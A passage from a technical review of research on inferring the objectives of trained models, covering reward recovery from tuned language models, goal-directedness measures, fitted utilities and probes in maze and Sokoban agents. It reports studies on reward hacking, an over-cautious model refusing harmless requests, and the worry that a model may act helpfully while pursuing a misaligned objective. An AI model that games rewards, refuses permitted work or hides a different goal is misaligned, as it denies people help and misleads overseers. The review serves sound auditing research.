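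The classifier therefore uses samples to estimate the implicit reward of direct preference optimization, apart from the factor $\beta$. Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can calculate this log-ratio directly, so it is a natural baseline for an auditor with access to the weights. Either method recovers the training reward, up to scale and a term that depends only on the prompt, only if tuning reached the optimum.

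The inferred reward identified the tuned output in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, with helpfulness as the known reward, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. These results are hard to judge without knowing how often the true reward would pick the tuned output, since a tuned model sometimes writes the more toxic text.

Bou and colleagues also call the reward's probabilities well calibrated, but their Brier score is too low for their error rate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, so every wrong pick contributes a squared gap of at least 0.25. An error rate of 24.8% therefore requires a Brier score of at least 0.062, yet they report 0.053 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The two figures must use different definitions or different data.

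### Does the distribution over rewards show what is uncertain?

An inferred distribution can show which parts of the reward the data leave undetermined. Bou and colleagues split their pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting distribution for the next. The log-determinant of the covariance, which measures the distribution's volume, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. They conclude that this effectively eliminates the ambiguity.

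The change is smaller than it looks. A typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only 16%, assuming there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B's internal vectors.

The approximation can also hide ambiguity because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose one feature marks the coin and another marks the right-hand wall, and the two always occur together. The data can then determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data add 99 units of precision to the sum, each weight's true standard deviation is still 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. The ambiguity would therefore appear nearly resolved, although "reach the coin" and "go right" still fit the data equally well.

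The distribution does help identify unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. Guessing gives 0.5.

The variance also correlated at 0.989 with an output's distance from the training data. For a linear reward, this follows almost directly from the definition, because the variance is a weighted sum of squared features. Distance alone might therefore flag the same texts. A stronger test would check whether high variance predicts errors in the reward.

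### Better classification with worse recovery

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult pairs of outputs. They tuned four models with 135 to 410 million parameters against a toxicity classifier and collected 20,000 pairs of tuned and untuned outputs for each. Their method adds a second component to the reward and trains it on "failures", the pairs whose outputs the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. The training either requires a larger reward gap between the outputs in these pairs or penalizes errors on them more heavily.

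To compare the recovered reward with the true reward, they use a distance called STARC. It subtracts the average from each set of rewards, divides each set by the sum of its absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets. Rewards that differ only by an added constant and a positive scaling factor have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 2. If three texts have true rewards 0, 1 and 2 and recovered rewards 0, 0.1 and 2, the distance is 0.46 even though the ranking is perfect.

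The table shows the maximum-entropy versions of the method for Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies texts, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified from the reward's own small margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

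The version that classifies best is the furthest from the true reward in Patel and colleagues' table, although they write that it is the closest. The version that comes closer uses toxicity labels, which an auditor investigating an unknown objective would not have.

They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. But the smaller set may exclude the true reward, so the proof doesn't support their inference that the result cannot move further from the truth. For example, if the tuned and untuned models both write harmless replies, the true rewards may be nearly equal, and a constraint that requires a large gap between them would then exclude the true reward.

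### Retraining language models on the recovered reward

All these researchers also used their recovered rewards to tune a fresh copy of a model. Joselowitz and colleagues measured how often the tuned models produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to elicit it.

| Model | Before tuning | True reward | Recovered reward | Reward recovered after failed tuning |
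|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The smaller model's result is good evidence that the recovered reward was useful, but the larger model's result is weak evidence because even the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, toxicity fell to about 9% with the standard recovered reward, 6% with the failure-aware one and 4% with the true reward.

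Retraining can reveal errors in a recovered reward that don't show up on the original pairs. When Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the reward from their first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. The pairs contained few or no such fragments, so they barely constrained the fragments' scores until the model started producing them.

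These tests are still easier than the disabled-ant test, because each new model starts from an untuned language model and is trained on similar prompts. A toxicity reward and a rule against swearing would give similar results on most of those prompts, but not on politely worded contempt or a historian quoting a slur. Testing both the tuned model and the recovered reward on such cases would help show which objective each one reflects, as moving the coin does.

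### A separate reward network and its features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, worked with Llama-2-7B and five different known reward models. For each of 50,000 prompts they collected one response from the tuned model and four from the untuned model, and trained a separate network of 98 million parameters to pick out the tuned one:

$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is the tuned one}) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x,y_j)}.$$

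With only one untuned response, this is the same comparison that Bou and colleagues used.

The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. (In the paper's introduction, Beigi and colleagues claim at least 0.89 in every case.) These are the strongest language-model results on ranking, and they cover more than toxicity. They don't establish that the differences between rewards are the right size, and Beigi and colleagues say their method needs only a reward that explains the change in behaviour.

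They also retrained the untuned model and compared it with copies of the tuned model made by simpler methods. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the tuned model in which GPT-4 chose the copy.

| Model | Average true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of tuned outputs | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 4.52 | 49.6% |
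| Original tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward restored 94% of the gain from tuning. Direct preference optimization restored 99% without a separate reward network, using tuned outputs as the preferred answers and untuned outputs as the rejected ones. The fact that a recovered reward can produce a similar model is therefore weak evidence that it matches the training reward.

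Beigi and colleagues built the separate network so that they could take it apart. Its last layer is linear, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to express the reward as a sum:

$$R(x,y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of a feature and $\omega_i$ its effect on the reward. To find features linked to reward hacking, they looked for ones that added an unusually large amount to the reward on responses labelled as hacked. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restatement and needless caveats. For an over-cautious model, they found 19, including ones for refusal templates and hedging.

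The combined contribution of these features detected hacked responses with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original reward and simple rules such as length. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained directly on the same roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so we can't tell how much the recovered reward adds. Because the method needs labels, it finds kinds of hacking that someone has already noticed.

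When the researchers penalized the features and tuned the over-cautious model again, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused harmful ones. But the features are from the 98-million-parameter network, which learned from the language model's outputs and had no access to its internal activity. The language model could therefore produce the same outputs without representing any of these features.

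## Behavioural measures of goal-directedness and utility

Recovery experiments start from a known reward, but for most systems nobody knows whether there is an objective to recover. Several groups have therefore tried to measure, from behaviour alone, how well an objective explains what a system does, allowing for the possibility that it explains very little.

### Predicting a mouse from its goal

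*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a numerical measure based on Dennett's view of goals. A policy scores highly for a utility function if assuming it pursues that function helps predict its actions.

An agent can pursue a goal incompetently, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. In environments like the can-collecting robot's, these are the soft-optimal policies $\pi_\lambda$ for the candidate utility $U$, where $\lambda$ is one divided by the temperature. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy is random, a large $\lambda$ makes it nearly optimal, and a negative $\lambda$ makes it work against the utility. The score uses whichever $\lambda$ predicts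 best and compares its predictions with random guessing among the $|A|$ actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\lambda(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

In their example, a mouse sees cheese equally often on its left and its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The soft-optimal policy moves towards the cheese with probability $e^\lambda/(e^\lambda + e^{-\lambda})$, which equals 0.8 when $\lambda = \log 2$. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

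The same calculation for other mice shows how the score depends on the utilities one considers.

| The mouse moves | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on which side the mouse ends up | Any utility over the cheese's side and the mouse's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese, 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Towards the cheese, always | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Away from the cheese, 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
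| Right, always | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as the one that seeks it, because a negative $\lambda$ fits the first as well as a positive $\lambda$ fits the second. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance. The units of the utility don't affect the score either, because $\lambda$ is fitted. If $\lambda$ were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would score 0.57 with utilities of ±1 and 0.67 with utilities of ±2, although both describe the same preference.

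### Unknown utilities

When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of candidate utilities and report the highest score. If that set is unrestricted, as in the last column of the table, each policy has some utility that fits it perfectly. The score is then $\log |A|$ minus the policy's entropy at each decision, summed over all decisions. This measures how predictable the policy is, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum, which is the triviality argument in numerical form.

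They avoid it by letting the utility depend on states of the environment but not on the system's own actions. They say an alternative is to penalize complicated utilities. They also warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Excluding actions is harder for a language model than in a maze, because the state contains every token the model has already chosen. It would be more informative to score the model against something the text affects, such as whether a user's program runs.

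One test of the score used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The goal region was lengthened from one square to four, and an optimal policy was scored at each length. When the utility function was unknown, a small neural network was trained to find the best-fitting function of the agent's position.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
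|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy pursues it. The best utility found still scores high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. In the top row, the search found a utility that scored lower than the true reward, even though the network should have been able to approximate that reward. A search with a neural network can therefore miss the best utility, so its result is only a lower bound.

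A low score can also come from using the wrong model of the agent's mistakes. An agent that followed the optimal policy except for random actions 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 for the best utility found. This is probably because soft-optimal policies make disastrous mistakes much less often than harmless ones, while this agent's random actions were as likely to take it towards the cliff as anywhere else.

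MEG can't distinguish a system's ends from its means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse can affect the cheese only by pressing a lever, the best-scoring utility function over lever positions scores at least as high as the best-scoring one over cheese. Telling ends from means would require something like Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting causal links. MEG is also computed only from behaviour in situations the system normally encounters, and MacDermott and colleagues leave extending it to altered environments for future work.

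### Agent or device

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a mechanical rule may predict behaviour better than either. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal with such rules directly. A "device" in their sense is a system one describes by its responses to inputs, and an "agent" is one described by what it optimizes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

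$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}},$$

where each $M$ is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agents or all the devices under consideration.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent tries to reach one balloon by the shortest route, with some rate of error. The devices choose a move based on the last move and the kind of square in front, which gives 24 possible situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

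| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Near 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Near 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Near 1 |
| Changes target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Near 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

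The verdicts depend on which explanations the method considers. The triangle that changes its target counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that can switch goals. Without them, the agent figure is 92.1 and "device" is strongly favoured. For the random triangle, guessing each move with probability 1/4 gives 138.6, better than both explanations. The method still assigns "device" a 92% probability because it has no third option.

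Allowing every possible program as a device creates a different problem, because some programs take a goal and plan for it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of such a planner to the description, so the evidence for "agent" can never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for their running time as well as their length, which weakens this effect.

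They say explicitly that an agent in their sense need not contain a goal. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without search. A description that listed the network's weights would be very long, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

### Language models with a stated goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask a narrower question: how fully does a model use its abilities for a goal in its prompt? They object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix up motivation with skill. Their score is

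$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where $R$ is the model's performance and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what it would achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17.4 cm, and the model builds 16.8 cm. It scores 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

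The tasks use three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- In Information Gathering, the model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%.
- In Cognitive Effort, it learns the heights and divides the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it must also build those towers. One action in five turns into a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the model 20% of the time.
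- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers tested each skill separately. For example, they asked a model only for the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 towers chosen with errors of that size. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, 30 times for each task and number of blocks.

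No model fully used its abilities on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poorly matched towers anyway.

The score differs from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers as well in that task as in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

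To test whether a longer conversation explained the lost performance, the researchers had the Gemini models do the separate steps one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities.

A model with a low score may still pursue a goal, since the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. The models are also old, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

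### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present a model with two outcomes, without giving it a goal, and ask which it would prefer. The model must answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They ask each question with the options in both orders, usually ten times, and average the answers.

They then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

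$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has a mean of 1, the other outcome has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks $x$ 84% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes but only 1,000 numbers to fit, so predicting held-out choices is a real test of the model.

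Across 23 language models, the fitted utilities predicted these choices more accurately as the models got larger. In the largest models, preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

Larger models also came closer to two properties that the fitting does not guarantee. First, the utility of a lottery approached the average utility of its prizes. Second, in 20 two-step scenarios, such as working hard for a promotion, the utilities approached a value function. Under a value function, if a good ending is worth 1 and a bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. The match was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely.

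Newer models also show this coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case.

### How stable the choices are

Critics doubt that such choices reveal one underlying ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' judgements change with the order of the options, the wording and the method of asking, and that models used as judges produce cyclic preferences. It proposes that one model may switch among several rankings. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes in the order $x, y, z$ in half its conversations and $z, y, x$ in the other half. Across all conversations, it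 prefers each outcome in a pair half the time, so a single utility function fitted to all its choices would show indifference, although the model has a strict ranking in each conversation.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether one stable utility in dollars can reproduce a model's numerical judgements. The model makes these judgements on behalf of a person it has read about, so they bear less directly on its own choices.

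Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depend on how the questions are presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable when the wording changes, but even with a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes, many choices between outcomes with similar utilities could still flip.

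They also found order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". They interpret this as a way to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. They report that averaging over both orders makes the utilities much more predictive.

The better fit shows that averaging removes a distortion, but it doesn't show that the models were indifferent. Suppose a model would choose $x$ 73% of the time without any label bias (a logit of 1), and a bias towards "A" adds 5 to the logit of whichever outcome has that label. The model then picks $x$ 99.8% of the time when $x$ is labelled "A" and 1.8% of the time when $x$ is labelled "B". The average is 51%, so a moderate preference looks like indifference.

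Small errors matter most for the exchange rates, the study's best-known claims. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of $N$ lives in a country as $a \ln N + b$ and conclude that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $\exp((b_1 - b_2)/a)$. With $a = 0.3$ and a gap of 0.69 between the $b$ values, the rate is about 10. An error of 0.2 in that gap would change the rate to about 5 or 19.

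### Why a good fit is not enough

A program that always picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet makes choices that contain no cycles. A utility function predicts all of them, and changing the labels or order of the options makes no difference. The fitted utility function correctly describes the program's answers but gives no information about what the program would do in any other setting. Lotteries would probably expose this program, but a more complex rule for answering questionnaires could pass that test too.

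More realistically, the utilities may belong to a role the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The weights were the same each time, so a fitted utility describes a model together with its prompt.

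One can learn more by checking whether the utilities predict other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though these answers are still stated choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap". If such gaps are common, the rankings are a better description of how models answer comparisons than of what models work towards.

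Changing the supposed objective is a stronger test. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. After fine-tuning, its open-ended answers matched the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. The answers therefore seem to have partly followed the new utilities. But fine-tuning can alter the whole network, so this result doesn't show where the utilities are encoded, or whether they are encoded at all.

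Everitt and colleagues' tasks come closer to editing the objective, because the same model sets out to build one tall tower or two equal ones depending on a sentence in its prompt. That sentence is an operative objective of the model and prompt together, and the score measures how strongly it governs the model's effort. The score does not show whether the weights encode a separate objective, such as pleasing the user. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system may behave helpfully because this serves a misaligned objective, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable.

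Researchers could use MEG and the agent-or-device comparison to rule out some descriptive objectives by applying both before and after a change in the environment. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" and "reach the coin" would score alike until the coin moved. An objective that kept predicting well through many such changes would be a better candidate for an operative one, but a large enough set of learned responses could produce the same actions. MacDermott and colleagues hope to score networks against utilities that depend on the networks' hidden states, so that the measure would include internal evidence. Researchers would still need an intervention to support a high score, as they do for a successful probe.

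## Probes and interventions inside trained networks

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a network computes the objective that fits that behaviour, so they also examine its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. They ask whether these numbers encode a value or a goal, and whether the network's choices depend on that encoding.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

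The simplest probes are linear. They predict a quantity $v$ from a vector of activations $h$:

$$\hat v = w \cdot h + b.$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some inputs and check the predictions on others. To intervene, they may add a multiple of a direction to $h$ (steering), set part of $h$ to zero (ablation), or replace part of it with activations from another input (resampling).

A probe can recover a quantity perfectly and still point in a direction that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose one activation is $h_1 = v + n$, where $n$ is unrelated noise, and another is $h_2 = n$. The probe $h_1 - h_2$ recovers $v$ exactly. If the output depends on $h_1 + h_2$, steering along the probe's direction raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount, so the output doesn't change, even though $v$ affects it through $h_1$. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a quantity.

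Real models can behave similarly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when its instructions conflicted. The direction that best separated the cases raised the steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probes raised the score to 0.530. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions that correct for correlated noise to different degrees, down to the uncorrected difference between two class averages. In every combination tested, the directions that steered best corrected relatively little. In the example above, the uncorrected difference between inputs with high and low $v$ changes only $h_1$, so it does move the output.

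Probes and interventions both need controls. A probe may compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the network, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input. An intervention may change behaviour just by damaging the network, so they compare it with random interventions of the same size.

### Confidence and cues

A decoded "value" may only restate the policy's confidence (how strongly its probabilities favour one action). The two are usually correlated, because a model that can identify the right action tends to succeed. The correlation fails when all the options are good or all are bad.

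| Situation | Soft Q-values | Probability of the likelier action | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good actions | 10 and 10 | 50% | 10.69 |
| A bad action and a worse one | −5 and −10 | 99.3% | −4.99 |

A value signal should be higher in the first situation, and a confidence signal should be higher in the second.

*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) decodes how strongly a model prefers one word order over another, such as "men and women" over "women and men". This preference is itself a probability of producing certain words, so decoding it does not separate preference from output probability. Steering mainly strengthened or weakened the model's existing preference in each language, much as changing the temperature would.

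An edited "goal" may likewise be a cue that triggers actions rather than a score that the network evaluates. A line-following robot goes wherever someone paints the line, so one change redirects many of its movements, but it never compares destinations. Researchers could test for this by giving a network two edited goals of different strengths at different distances. If the network evaluates them, it should travel farther for a sufficiently stronger goal, but if they are cues, it should choose whichever is easier to detect, regardless of distance.

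Editing a network's estimate of the value of its current situation should have no direct effect on its next action, because the soft value of a situation is the same for every available action and cancels out of the softmax. Values affect choices when the network compares the outcomes of different actions, or when it uses the value of its current situation to decide whether to change its approach.

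### A maze network and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a 3.5-million-parameter policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

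In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, always predicting that the policy would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A planner that weighed the length of the journey would use the number of steps, so this result is consistent with the cheese acting as a visual cue that has more influence when it is closer in the image.

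A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid laid over the maze. The researchers found by eye that 11 of them track the cheese. In each of 200 mazes, they replaced these 11 channels' activations with activations from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, although they also carry some other information.

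Instead of using another maze, the researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The policy often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If a ten-step path had exactly those values, the policy would walk straight to the target 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

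This is good evidence that the location signal drives behaviour, but the signal represents where the cheese is, so changing it redirects the policy without changing its goal. Another experiment supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the policy seek cheese less, often as if the cheese were invisible. Adding it had no effect.

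The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Edits to a planner with a stored destination could send it anywhere in the maze, so the network has at most a limited version of such a planner. Placing two artificial cheese signals of different strengths at different distances would test whether the network weighs them against each other.

### A Sokoban agent and its plans

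In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board. The agent has no built-in model of the game. Its three recurrent layers carry information forward in time and run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

The researchers trained small probes to predict two things about each square from its 32 numbers: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were searching for a plan.

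The researchers also tested an alternative hypothesis, that the agent plans by storing a list of its next ten actions. They rejected this hypothesis because probes for those actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to one square to start the agent or the box on the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

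| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about the same size as the probe vectors. The random vectors' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random edits must have worked fairly often. The third layer's results are the most convincing, because the probe vectors succeeded for the agent's route in almost every level and the random vectors almost never succeeded for the box's route.

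The decoded plans specify a direction for each square, so they can't be a restatement of confidence. The edit marked only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. The edits changed the agent's plan but not its objective, because in every successful case it still pushed all the boxes onto targets. The agent loses only 0.01 points for each extra step on the long route and earns 10 points for finishing.

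The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a decoded plan starts with an impossible route and then changes to a possible one. These examples are consistent with a search that scores candidate plans, but they don't show where in the network the score is. Finding it would require changing how good one plan seems to the agent without changing the plan's steps, then checking whether the agent picks another.

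The Sokoban agent has an explicit value output, which its training algorithm used as a critic. The maze network was trained with PPO, which normally fits a value estimate too. Language models are better examples of policies that never learned values, because their only output is a set of logits for the next token.

### Feedback and prediction errors in language models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, asked whether models tuned on human feedback accurately learn the preferences in that feedback. They trained probes to estimate the feedback signal from a tuned model's activations and compared the estimates with the true feedback. To make the probes easier to interpret, they trained them on sparse autoencoder features. They then checked whether GPT-4 had described the features associated with positive feedback as relevant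 to it.

Agreement with GPT-4's descriptions supports the claim that the probes found relevant information. It doesn't show that tuning put the information there, because a model can detect politeness without having been rewarded for it. Training the same probe on the model before tuning would show which information was already there and which came from feedback. Changing the features while the tuned model generates text would show whether the model uses them.

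A clearer case of value learning comes from a model that learned only to predict text. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement-learning tasks in its prompt, and the model learned to solve them from the examples. Sparse autoencoders revealed features that closely match the temporal-difference error,

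$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which measures how much better things turned out than expected. If an option is worth 0.5 on average and the task then ends, a payment of 1 gives an error of +0.5 and a payment of 0 gives −0.5. Both payments are equally surprising, so a feature that tracks the sign of the error can't be a measure of surprise or confidence alone.

Demircan and colleagues also changed these features and concluded that they are causally involved in computing temporal-difference errors and Q-values. This makes the cue explanation less likely, since the features help update the values of the options and do more than trigger an action. But these values belong to the game in the prompt, and a model could track them accurately without having a preference about the outcome. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce mechanisms for computing values, but it doesn't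 establish whether the model has a value function of its own that persists across prompts.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a value that represents the model's own chance of answering correctly. They trained a probe to predict this chance from one layer's activations as the model writes. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that fewer than 1% of the layer's activations were enough to preserve the probe's accuracy. They call these activations value neurons.

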